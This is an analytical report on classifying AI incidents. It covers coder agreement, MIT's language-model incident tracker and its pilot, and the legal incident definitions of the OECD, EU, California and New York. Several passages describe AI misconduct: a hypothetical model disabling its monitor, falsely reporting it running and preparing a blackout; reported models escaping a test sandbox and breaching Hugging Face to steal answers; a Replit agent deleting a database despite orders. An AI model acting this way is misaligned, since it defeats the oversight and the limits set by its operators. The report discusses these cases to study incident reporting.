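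The incidents have to be new because the group wrote its definitions around the 39 it discussed. Members may remember what they decided about a case, and a definition revised to settle that case will handle it well. The incidents should also be drawn at random, because picking very different cases is a good way to find gaps in a taxonomy but doesn't show how well coders would agree on a typical incident.

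The lead of 0.18 could still reflect ordinary skill instead of unwritten rules. To find out, the organizers could have a second group practice for nine rounds with the same codebook but no contact with the first. If the codebook contains the rules that matter, members of different groups should agree about as often as members of the same group. If agreement is high within each group but not between them, each group has developed its own conventions.

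### What has changed since the first rounds

By September 2025, the taxonomy had reached at least version 1.7, which Vei and colleagues cite. Eight of the nine harm types appear in their tables with the same names as in the 2024 paper, and the ninth, environmental harm, had no entries in their data. The top level therefore seems to have changed little.

The lower levels of the taxonomy changed more. The data from March and April 2024 contain both "Emotional & psychological" and "Psychological" as harm types, with nearly the same specific harms under each. The group had presumably renamed the type partway through without updating the earlier annotations. Vei and colleagues analyzed the two labels as separate categories. The categories scored 0.70 and 0.73 on a measure of the extent to which harm falls on the groups ranked as most severely affected, so the split had little effect on the ranking.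 But anyone who counted psychological harms using only one label would have missed those recorded under the other. Giving the harm type a permanent identifier, as Cimino recommends, would have prevented this.

Other changes affect what coders can record. "Anxiety/distress" in the spring data became "anxiety/depression" in the published paper, which defines it as a decline in mental health. The paper also lists "trauma", meaning severe and lasting shock. The Baltimore student may have been badly frightened without suffering either, but a coder could readily have recorded his distress under the older label.

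### Flexibility and stability

Abercrombie and colleagues argue that a taxonomy of harms from new technology must be flexible, whereas stability suits taxonomies of plants and animals. They say that new uses will create harms that no current category covers, and that existing definitions will need to change. They expect most additions to be specific harms and few to be new harm types.

The taxonomy's designers are right that a fixed list would soon be out of date. Frequent changes also cause few problems for several of its intended uses. A teacher looking for examples of AI-related discrimination, for instance, doesn't need this year's category to match last year's. But the designers also want the taxonomy to help regulators track violations and set priorities, which requires counts that are comparable over time. AIAAIC could be as flexible as its volunteers want if it used permanent codes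 and listed its changes with every release, as MedDRA does.

Keeping most changes at the lower level is a sensible way to protect long-term trends, and it resembles WHO's decision to keep broad ICD-11 categories usable on their own. But this approach works only if specific harms stay within their types. "Dignity loss" was a psychological harm in the spring 2024 data but comes under human rights in the published taxonomy. Suppose that 100 incidents had at least one psychological harm, and that dignity loss was the only psychological harm in 20 of them. After the move, the psychological total would fall to 80, a comparability ratio of 0.8, even though the harm type has kept its name.

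Adding specific harms can also change the totals. A coder whose menu lists water use, electronic waste and carbon emissions is more likely to record an environmental harm than one who has to think of it unprompted. Environmental harms could then seem to rise in the year the menu grew. Recoding a sample of old incidents with the new menu would measure the effect, but it would take more volunteer time. The taxonomy had already taken hundreds of hours by 2024, and Abercrombie and colleagues doubted that the group could sustain that effort long term.

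## The MIT AI Incident Tracker and language models as coders

AIAAIC's volunteers doubted that they could keep up their work, and CSET stopped coding incidents in 2024. Atherton reports that the AI Incident Database still added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to code the database's reports. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that the tracker covers 1,600 incidents. That is more than five times as many as CSET's coders classified in two years.

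*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) gives two reasons for building the tool. The volume of reports is growing, and a model can apply a new or revised taxonomy to old incidents, which would otherwise stay in the old categories.

### Two taxonomies of risk

The tracker uses two taxonomies from MIT's AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks drawn from published documents. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) built them by starting with the existing classifications that fitted best and trying to place every risk in them. When a risk didn't fit, they changed a category or added one.

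The Causal Taxonomy classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system caused it, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. Each of these three factors has an "other" option for unclear cases. The Domain Taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Subdomains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | Exposure to toxic content |
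| Privacy and security | 2 | Leaking sensitive information |
| Misinformation | 2 | False or misleading information |
| Malicious actors | 3 | Fraud and scams |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | Overreliance and unsafe use |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 6 | Governance failure |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | Lack of capability or robustness |

These categories describe what people worry about, and some don't fit incidents well. "Governance failure" and "competitive dynamics", for example, are conditions that make harm more likely rather than events that harm somebody. The domains also mix harms with causes. In the Baltimore case, a coder could choose "lack of capability or robustness" because the detector misread a bag of chips, or "overreliance and unsafe use" because the false alert still led to an armed police response. The tracker allows only one subdomain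 per incident, so the coder has to leave one of these problems out.

When Mylius described the tracker in April 2025, the Domain Taxonomy had 23 subdomains. The 24th came with version 3 of the repository, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) dates to the same month. *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, says the new subdomain covers multi-agent risks, such as collusion or cascading failures among AI systems. Version 4, in December 2025, added nine documents but no subdomain. Under the 23 subdomains, multi-agent incidents had to be coded as something else, so a chart of them would start at zero and rise in 2025 even if such incidents were just as common before.

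The subdomains' numbers also vary between publications. In Slattery and colleagues' paper, 4.2 is cyberattacks and 4.3 is fraud, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* swaps the two. Anyone who merged two datasets by number alone could count fraud as cyberattacks. Cimino's permanent, meaningless identifiers prevent this kind of error.

### Severity ratings and the first pipeline

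The Domain Taxonomy has no category for bodily injury or lost money, so Mylius added a severity scale adapted from CSET's harm taxonomy. The scale covers ten kinds of harm. Five are mostly material: bodily injury, lost money, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The other five are privacy violations, unequal treatment, breaches of people's rights, the weakening of democratic norms, and toxic or malicious content.

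The ten harm categories did not include psychological harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* explains that ratings run from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) and that MIT added measurable criteria to CSET's categories. Mylius does not claim that a 4 for financial loss is as bad as a 4 for physical harm, so adding up an incident's ratings would make no sense.

The original pipeline sent each incident to a model twice. In the first step, the model summarized the reports, listed the harms, and assigned the domain, subdomain and causal codes. In the second, it rated severity from the structured list of harms alone. Mylius withheld the original articles from this step because their commentary had contributed to wrong ratings. This should keep a headline's tone from raising the score, but the second step also can't recover anything the first left out, such as the handcuffs in the Baltimore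 case if the summary omitted them.

Early spot checks suggested that the model's severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points in roughly 20 percent of incidents, a large gap on a five-point scale. A few ratings were much further off, in some cases because the reports lacked detail or were inconsistent. Differences were more common for harms that depend on wording, such as violations of rights, than for harms that can be counted. The model wrote a short justification for each code, so a person could usually see where it had gone wrong. Mylius advised treating the tracker's trends as illustrative.

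### The June 2026 pilot

MIT first compared the models' labels with those of independent human coders in June 2026. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research each read the raw reports on ten incidents. The sample had one incident from each domain and a second from each of the three most common domains. The reviewers followed the same instructions as the models and were told to ignore anything they knew from elsewhere. They then discussed their differences and settled on consensus labels.

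They coded harm severity, the domain and subdomain from the Domain Taxonomy, the Causal Taxonomy, and the risk level under the EU AI Act, which ranges from minimal to unacceptable. Before discussion, their quadratic weighted kappa was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the EU risk level. The severity figure covers 100 ratings from only ten incidents. Most incidents probably involve only one or two of the ten harms, so the severity kappa may be low partly because kappa tends to be lower when some categories are rare.

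MIT then compared eight models' labels with the consensus labels. Four of the models were Anthropic's (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6), two were Google's (Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B), and the others were OpenAI's GPT 5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. The tracker was using Sonnet 4 at the time.

With the original prompt, all eight models agreed with the consensus on the causal codes better than the two reviewers had agreed with each other. Several also exceeded the reviewers' agreement on severity. Most came close to it on domains, and the models that fell short on subdomains did so by about one incident. The EU risk level was much harder. Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Gemma 3 27B and GPT 5.2 all had a weighted kappa below zero, so their ratings matched the consensus less well than random ratings would have. Of the models' errors, 43 percent were too high and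 57 percent too low, so shifting every rating up or down would not have helped.

MIT asked Opus 4.6 to read the models' explanations, especially where the models disagreed with the consensus, and to propose five clarifications to the prompt. The team tested each separately, then all five together. With the combined prompt, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on all five tasks. The team concluded that model coding has "comparable accuracy to the human baseline".

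### A weak baseline and a reused sample

That conclusion is too strong, because the pilot measured agreement with two people rather than accuracy, and those two people agreed poorly on severity. A model can score above 0.31 and still give many incidents a rating that a careful reader would reject.

The comparison also favors the models, because the human baseline is the two reviewers' agreement with each other, while each model is scored on its agreement with their consensus. Suppose two reviewers agree on six of ten incidents. They discuss the other four and adopt each reviewer's code for two of them. Each reviewer's original codes then match the consensus on eight incidents. A model that matches it on seven beats the "human baseline" of six, although it did worse than either reviewer. A fairer baseline would be each reviewer's original agreement with the consensus or, better still, with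 a consensus that other people had reached.

The pilot's ten incidents also cover at most ten of the 24 subdomains, because each incident has one label. The pilot therefore gives no evidence on whether any model would correctly label a real case from the other 14 or more.

Revising the prompt on the same ten incidents can also make it look more accurate than it is. Suppose six prompts each have a true accuracy of 60 percent. Each has about a 17 percent chance of getting at least eight of the ten incidents right. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one of the six would do so would be about 67 percent. Real prompts share many errors, so the effect is smaller, but the best score of several still overstates the chosen prompt's accuracy. The clarifications in the pilot also came from mistakes on these ten incidents, so they may resolve those cases without improving accuracy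 on new ones.

A larger sample reduces the first of these effects but does not remove the second. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 whether incidents had happened at work. Two researchers coded 100 random incidents with a kappa of 0.79, and GPT-5's kappa with their consensus was 0.66. The team then looked for the main sources of error, added rules to the prompt and reran it on the same 100 incidents, which raised kappa to 0.85. Applied to all 1,256 incidents, the revised prompt classified 286 as workplace incidents. It is probably better than the original, but nobody knows whether its kappa on the remaining incidents is nearer to 0.85 or 0.66.

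The remedy is to set aside some human-coded incidents until the prompt is final. MIT plans to do this and to have people review a larger sample.

### What other comparisons found

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) treated the model as one more coder and calculated kappa for every pair of coders, which avoided the mismatch between baseline and score. An analyst writes a question, such as how often chatbots encourage self-harm, and the model decides whether each incident matches the subject and the kind of event in the question. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on two topics, injuries or damage from autonomous vehicles and self-harm linked to chatbots. Three people coded the first topic and four coded the second, without seeing the model's answers.

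| Average kappa | Vehicles: two people | Vehicles: model and person | Chatbots: two people | Chatbots: model and person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right subject | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Right event | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Both | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On the combined decision, the model agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. This result can be genuine if individuals make different mistakes and the model's codes fall somewhere between theirs. But for vehicles, the model was much worse than people at judging whether the right kind of event had occurred, which the combined figure doesn't show.

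One person's codes for the chatbot topic matched the model's perfectly, with a kappa of 1.0. No other pair came close, and Mengesha and colleagues suspect label leakage, meaning the person may have seen the model's answers after all. Without that pair, the model's average kappa on the combined decision would fall from 0.81 to about 0.75, still above the 0.68 between people. Because the exercise used only three or four pairs per topic and a single run of one model, Mengesha and colleagues describe it as a sanity check, not a proof of equivalence.

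The chatbot example also shows that a kappa on matching can miss how much a few matches affect the harm estimate. The model found two matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025, but its estimate of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase came from two records about general patterns, one of which drew on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. A person inspecting the matches spotted this easily.

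Results on other material are mixed. In the 2024 test of an AI security taxonomy, ChatGPT agreed with human coders less than they agreed with each other, so *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* recommends language models only as support for human coders. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to code how companies and others responded to 1,060 AIAAIC incidents. On a sample of 200, human coders agreed with each other on 93 percent of the actions, and the model matched their codes on 87 percent. For who was involved, the figures were 90 and 79 percent. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement.

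More recent results are closer to parity. *Forensic Schema for Psychological Manipulation in Cyber Fraud* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.68 between two people and 0.69 between model and person on 228 fraud reports. The lowest kappas between people, 0.48 and 0.49, were for tactics with fewer than 30 cases. However, *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) reports a negative result. It proposes calling a model "unusable" as a replacement for a human coder if kappa is between 0 and 0.2, and gives a still harsher label to values below zero. Four of the eight models in MIT's pilot had kappas below zero for the EU risk level before the prompt changed.

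These studies used different tasks, measures and models, so their results can't be read as a steady improvement from 2024 to 2026. The gap between Mengesha and colleagues' two topics is also as large as most of the gaps between studies. Newer models will probably code better, but a maintainer still has to test the model they use on their own categories.

Measured accuracy also depends on how people check the labels. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) used a model to sort Reddit posts into categories of AI harm. Two researchers then judged whether all, some or none of the model's labels were correct for each of 60 posts. They agreed with each other on 71.7 percent of posts (AC1 0.645), and by their consensus 89.2 percent of the labels were correct. But people who see a plausible label first may accept it even if they would have chosen a different one on their own. Checking only the assigned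 labels also can't reveal harms that the model missed.

### When three models vote

*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) checks a well-known ranking of security risks, which practitioners choose by vote, against 6,639 incidents. Three models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) independently put each incident into one of 20 categories or marked it out of scope. A reviewer coded 1,200 of the incidents before looking at the models' votes, and the team verified another set of 323 classifications by hand.

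They measured precision, the share of incidents filed under a category that belong there. It was 93 percent for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into text that a model reads. It was 13 percent for weaknesses in vector databases, which many AI applications use to look up information. Most of the misfiled incidents belonged in neighboring categories, such as poisoned training data. An average for the whole taxonomy would have hidden this difference between categories.

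Some of the confusion came from overlapping categories. A deepfake video that spreads political lies is misinformation, a weaponized use of AI, and a way around safety filters through video. The taxonomy has a category for each, and human reviewers also had trouble choosing among them. The precision checks covered only reports from software vulnerability databases, so they don't directly measure precision on the 342 incidents from AIAAIC, which most resemble those in a harm database.

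Voting helps only when models make different mistakes. If three models each get 20 percent of incidents wrong, independently, at least two will be wrong on about 10 percent of incidents. If they all get the same incidents wrong, a vote leaves the error rate at 20 percent. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. A precision of 13 percent is hard to explain if the three models' errors were mostly independent. Three human coders may share assumptions as well, but a maintainer can recruit people with different backgrounds more easily than find models trained on different text.

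Asking one model several times is weaker still. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) had a model classify each incident three times and kept the categories that appeared at least twice. This removes some random variation but doesn't help when the model misreads a definition every time.

Self-consistency is different from accuracy, since a model that rated every incident "moderate" would be perfectly consistent but useless. In MIT's pilot, Opus 4.6 was the most consistent of the eight models, giving the same code 94 percent of the time on average across three runs on the same incidents. Haiku 4.5 was the least consistent, at 69 percent, yet it was among the three models that most clearly beat the human baseline on severity.

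Consistency is still worth measuring because it shows the minimum amount the codes will change for no reason. At 94 percent consistency, rerunning the same model with the same prompt on 1,600 incidents could change about 100 codes in each taxonomy, compared with about 500 at 69 percent. Many of the changes would cancel out in the totals, but a small category could easily grow or shrink noticeably.

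### A new model as a break in the series

Replacing the model changes how incidents are measured, even if the categories and definitions stay the same and the new model is better. Suppose 160 incidents in an archive involve privacy harm. The old model identifies half of them, and 80 percent of the incidents it labels as privacy harms are correct, so it reports 100. The new model identifies three quarters of them with 90 percent precision, so it reports 133. The comparability ratio is 1.33, although the incidents and codebook are the same. If the old model coded the incidents from 2025 and the new one coded those from 2026, a chart would show privacy harms rising by a third even if the true number had not changed.

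Lambros and Wilson found an effect of this kind. The baseline classifier behind their ranking never marked an incident as out of scope, although about 38 percent of the human-checked incidents were. A newer model recognized roughly half of these. The order of the risks hardly changed, so the switch matters little for a top-ten list. It would distort a trend, however, because incidents that the baseline had counted under some risk would disappear from the totals.

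Such changes are easy to miss. Mylius's tool used "the latest version" of Claude Sonnet, a description that can stay the same when the model changes. In June 2026 the tracker was using Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released only after Mylius's post, so the model must have changed at least once. Unless MIT recoded the older incidents at the time, its charts combine the work of two coders. Changing the prompt can have the same effect, as the EU risk levels in the pilot showed.

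However, a model can recode every incident in a database, which would be too much work for any group of volunteers. When WHO revises the ICD, statisticians double-code only a sample of deaths, and only if they have the staff. MIT plans to recode all its incidents with its new model and prompts, which would put them under the same version and remove the break between versions. The multi-agent subdomain could then include incidents from before 2025, if the original reports mention the other agents.

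Recoding every incident with a new model replaces one consistent set of errors with another and changes published figures for past years. A researcher who cited last year's count of privacy harms must be able to find it again, so the maintainers would have to keep the old codes, along with the model version and the prompt. Comparing the two full sets takes little extra work, and it gives a comparability ratio for every category and shows which category each incident moved to. The comparison can't show which model was right, so people also have to code some of the incidents on which the models differ and a few on which they agree.

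The old model also has to remain available, because once a company withdraws it, nobody can run it on new incidents to check whether a jump in the counts is real. Maintainers can avoid this problem by keeping their own copy of a model with downloadable weights. Kimi K2.5, one such model, was among the two strongest in MIT's pilot, so a maintainer might not have to give up much agreement to get a coder that stays the same for ten years.

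## Incident definitions in OECD guidance and in law

A taxonomy can sort only the incidents that reach a database, and that depends on how the people collecting reports define an incident. Governments now have their own definitions and can fine companies for not reporting events that meet them. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the European Union required incident reports for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws requiring them.

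The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) proposed common terms in its 2024 paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, which calls actual harms "incidents" and potential ones "hazards". The terms are not binding, and each country can decide which incidents and hazards to address.

### Where the definitions differ

The table compares the OECD's main terms with "serious incident" in the EU AI Act and "critical safety incident" in California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition.

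| Term | Must harm have occurred? | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | Yes | Harm to health, property, communities or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or violation of rights |
| OECD serious incident | Yes | Graver versions of the same harms, such as a death |
| OECD hazard | No | An incident is plausible |
| EU serious incident | Yes | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of laws protecting fundamental rights |
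| California critical safety incident | Yes, except when a model deceives its developer | Death or injury from tampering with a model or losing control of it, harm from a catastrophe, or deception that shows greater catastrophic risk |

The OECD and EU definitions both include harm that an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to. If a hospital's AI software misses a tumor, the radiologist relies on its result, and the patient dies, the death could count under either definition.

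California's law covers far fewer deaths. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, applies only to frontier models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evaded control. The suicide of the fourteen-year-old Character.AI user could count as an incident under the OECD definition, but it would not be a critical safety incident under California's law.

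The EU AI Act's clause on fundamental rights has no severity threshold. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025), the Commission's draft guidance adds one by limiting the clause to significant interference on a large scale. If the Baltimore weapons detector had been in a European school and the law had classed it as high-risk, the wrongful detention of one student might have met the Act's wording but not the guidance's threshold.

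### One near miss under every definition

Suppose a power company uses a frontier model to maintain its control software. The model switches off its developer's monitoring tool, falsely reports that the tool is still running, and prepares a change that would black out a city. An engineer notices the change and stops it.

Under the OECD's definitions, this is a hazard because nobody was harmed, and a serious one because a blackout could kill hospital patients. It is not a serious incident under the EU AI Act, which counts only harm that occurred. In California, the developer would probably have to report it, because the model deceived the developer outside a test and came close to causing a disaster. The AI Incident Database would count it as a near harm, but only if it became public.

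Changing a few facts changes the answers. The table assumes that the EU's reporting rules cover the system.

| What happens | OECD | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model deceives its developer, but the engineer prevents the blackout | Hazard | Not reportable | Probably reportable |
| The engineer prevents the blackout, and there was no deception | Hazard | Not reportable | Not reportable |
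| The city loses power, but nobody is hurt and there was no deception | Incident | Depends on "serious and irreversible" | Not reportable unless the damage is catastrophic |
| The blackout kills a patient, and there was no deception | Serious incident | Reportable | Reportable if it resulted from "loss of control" |

When a model endangers a city's power supply, California requires a report only if the model deceived its developer, even though the danger is the same without the deception. Even an actual blackout might not have to be reported in the EU, where the disruption must be irreversible, because a power cut that ends the same evening is hard to call irreversible.

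The jurisdictions' definitions also treat a real event from July 2026 differently. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models in an environment without internet access. The models used an unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report this under the definition shared by California, New York and Illinois.

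Nobody was injured, so only the clause on deception could apply. The models bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but public accounts don't show whether they tried to hide it. The clause also excludes tests designed to elicit the deception, and OpenAI designed this test to elicit hacking, though not an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena think the hardest condition to meet is that the event must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

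Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California also said the breach did not meet its threshold. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, find that the breach was reportable in the EU but warn that future incidents of this kind may not be. OpenAI did disclose the breach to the EU's AI Office.

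The gap in California's law was partly deliberate. *SB 53* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), an analysis for legislators, lists changes made to address opponents' concerns, including one that limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that caused harm. If "loss of control" had still counted without an injury, OpenAI might well have had to report the breach. That August, the company asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

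### Why a vague word costs more in law

Coders in a research project would also disagree about what counts as "deceptive", which would show up as a low alpha, but the team could then rewrite the definition and recode the same incidents. Under SB 53, the developer decides whether its own model was deceptive, usually before any outsider has seen the evidence. If it decides the model wasn't, there may be no report to recode.

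Companies will also interpret the word differently. If one reports every doubtful case and another reports none, their totals will reflect legal judgment more than how their models behave. Even the two reviewers in MIT's pilot, who faced no fines, often disagreed about the EU's risk levels. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk information. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* gives the EU's maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of turnover.

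Arnold and Llerena object that reporting under the law can depend on whether a model was deceptive, which may take an investigation to establish, even though a report is supposed to tell the government that there is something to investigate. They would make reporting depend on how much the government or the public could learn about risks from an event, for example because it was unexpected or revealed a dangerous capability. That standard would have covered the Hugging Face breach. But "unexpected" is also vague, and a company that had predicted its model's behavior might claim an exemption. Arnold and Llerena therefore want an agency with the power to clarify the terms, which seems more important than finding the perfect word.

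### Deadlines and what a report contains

| Law | Usual deadline | Urgent cases |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days, or 10 for a death | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | Same |
| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
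| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

When a reporting deadline starts matters as much as how long it is. California's 15 days run from when a developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company still debating whether its model was deceptive could argue that it hasn't discovered one. In the text published by the New York State Senate, the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. This leaves less room for delay, although both laws define the incident the same way.

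California requires a report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymized totals once a year. An incident could therefore be on file with the state but missing from every public database. If the definition later changes, outside researchers won't be able to recalculate the old totals, because they won't have seen the individual cases.

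### How each definition can change

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident is in the law itself, so only an amendment by the European Parliament and the member states can change it. The Commission can change some other parts, including the list of high-risk uses, by delegated act, a faster procedure in which Parliament and the member states normally have three months to object. Adding a use to that list would bring more companies under the reporting rules, so the number of reported serious incidents could rise even if the definition stayed the same.

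Guidance is the easiest to revise, but the Commission has been slow to issue it. It published a draft and a reporting template in September 2025 and took comments until November 7, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025). It appears not to have issued a final version by early December 2026, although companies had expected to need one by August.

The delay matters less than it might have, because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation 2026/1744 moved the main deadline back 16 months to December 2, 2027. Some systems have until August 2028. Article 73's reporting rules apply to providers of high-risk systems, so in practice the postponement probably delays those reports too. Article 55 separately requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report to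 the AI Office. The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, so even this urgent amendment took most of a year.

California took almost nine months to enact SB 53, from January 7 to September 29, 2025. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who must report. The definition of "critical safety incident", which did not cover the Hugging Face breach, gets no similar review.

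New York changed its definition faster. Its legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act in which, according to Sidhu and colleagues, safety incidents depended on harm thresholds such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. An amendment replaced this with California's definition. LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08828* (2026) shows that the amendment took 11 weeks, from January 8 to March 27, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* explains that a new office can issue regulations, so New York may be able to clarify "deceptive" without another legislative vote. From 2028, the office will also publish any changes it recommends to the law.

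### The OECD's reporting framework and news monitor

In 2025, the OECD followed its definitions with a common reporting framework of 29 criteria. People reporting an incident state whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and can choose more specific causes such as overreliance, misuse or human error. They also describe how autonomous the system was, whether several systems interacted, and which groups were affected, such as children or businesses.

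The Commission's template focuses more on identifying the product. It has fields for serial numbers and software versions, and covers causes mostly through open questions. It also includes an "end date" without defining it, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, so one company might give the day it fixed the system and another the day the harm stopped. The Commission wants its approach to align with the OECD's, but a researcher who pooled these reports with California's could rely on little more than a date and a description.

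The OECD also runs an online monitor of incidents and hazards reported in the news. Software gathers articles, groups those about the same event, and classifies them. Whether an event is classified as an incident or a hazard therefore depends on what journalists wrote. A story about a car that "nearly hit" a cyclist describes a hazard, even if the cyclist fell and broke a wrist but the journalist never heard about the injury.

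A test of such software should report more than overall accuracy, because most news about AI doesn't describe an incident. Suppose 1,000 of 50,000 articles do. A classifier that finds 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others would be right about nearly 98 percent of the articles. But it would flag 900 articles correctly and 980 wrongly, so more than half of the flagged articles would not describe an incident. A test should also report how often the software counts one event as two because two articles covered it.

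### One standard definition or several

The main argument for a single definition is that it would let countries pool their reports. Serious incidents are rare, and one country may have too few to show a pattern. A company that operates in several jurisdictions would also have to decide only once whether an event counts as an incident. Sidhu and colleagues accept competing taxonomies but consider conflicting legal definitions a real problem, because legal definitions create obligations and a company must obey every law that applies to it.

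California, New York and Illinois have already moved toward a common definition. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) credits California's SB 53 with inspiring the frameworks in the other two states. But the Hugging Face breach showed the risk of copying a definition, because all three states' frameworks had the same gap. The EU's AI Office received a report under a different law. If the EU had adopted California's wording as a world standard, OpenAI might have had no duty to report the breach to any of these governments.

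Definitions also serve different purposes. A research archive can include near misses, since a doubtful entry takes only a few minutes of an editor's time. A law that imposes fines needs a higher threshold, or at least a lighter duty for minor events. Two experts who helped with the OECD's definitions had worked on the AI Incident Database, according to UL Research Institutes' *Digital Safety Research Institute Helps Define AI Safety Terminology*. The database nonetheless counts near harms as incidents, whereas the OECD calls them hazards.

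Standardizing the facts in a report would be more useful than standardizing the threshold for filing one. Every report could state whether anyone was harmed and how badly, what prevented worse harm, whether the model concealed anything, and whether the event happened during a test. Each government could then keep its own threshold, and researchers with access to the reports could work out which incidents would have counted elsewhere. Events below every threshold would still be missing, so comparable totals would also require every government to collect a shared minimum set of incidents, including serious near misses.

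## New failures of chatbots and agents as a test of existing categories

After an incident meets a database's definition, someone still has to categorize it. The CSET, AIAAIC and MIT categories mostly date from 2024 or earlier, before AI agents were in wide use. Two well-known cases show how far these categories can apply to new kinds of failure.

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a company founder's live production database. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the founder had ordered a freeze on changes and had repeatedly told the agent not to make any.

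The other case is the death of a fourteen-year-old, which Jiao and colleagues coded as physical harm. He began using the companion chatbot Character.AI in April 2023 and became intensely attached to one of its characters. Over the next ten months he withdrew from his family and friends, despite his mother's attempts to restrict his time on the app. He took his own life in February 2024. A lawsuit alleges that the chatbot reinforced his attachment.

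### Two cases under three taxonomies

The codings in this table are illustrations that follow the published categories. The three teams did not assign these codes, and a careful coder could defend different ones.

| | Replit database | Character.AI user's death |
|---|---|---|
| CSET harm | Tangible: financial loss or property damage | Tangible: death, if the coder accepts a direct link |
| AIAAIC harm types | Financial and business | Physical and psychological |
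| MIT subdomain | Lack of capability or robustness | Overreliance and unsafe use |
| MIT causal codes | AI, intent "other", after deployment | Human or AI, unintentional, after deployment |
| Main thing left out | The agent broke an explicit instruction | Under CSET, the months of attachment and isolation |

The harm in the Replit case is easy to classify. The company lost data, and each taxonomy lets coders record financial loss or property damage. Coders may disagree about whether a database is property, or how to grade the loss if the company later recovered some of the data, but they would have the same disagreements if a fire had destroyed the database.

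The new part is how the agent failed: it disobeyed a clear instruction and had enough access to do so. AIAAIC deliberately leaves out causes. CSET records how autonomous the system was but not whether it disobeyed anyone, so a coder would put the disobedience in the notes. MIT's closest subdomain is "lack of capability or robustness", which would also fit the weapons detector near Baltimore. A coder might prefer MIT's subdomain for AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with people's, but public reports don't show what goal, if any, led the agent to delete the database. For the same reason, the coder would probably choose "other" for intent in MIT's taxonomy.

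Apart from that one answer, the Replit case would add nothing to the residual categories, so maintainers who watch only for growth in "other" would see little sign of a new problem. A new problem can go unnoticed just as easily in a broad category with an ordinary name.

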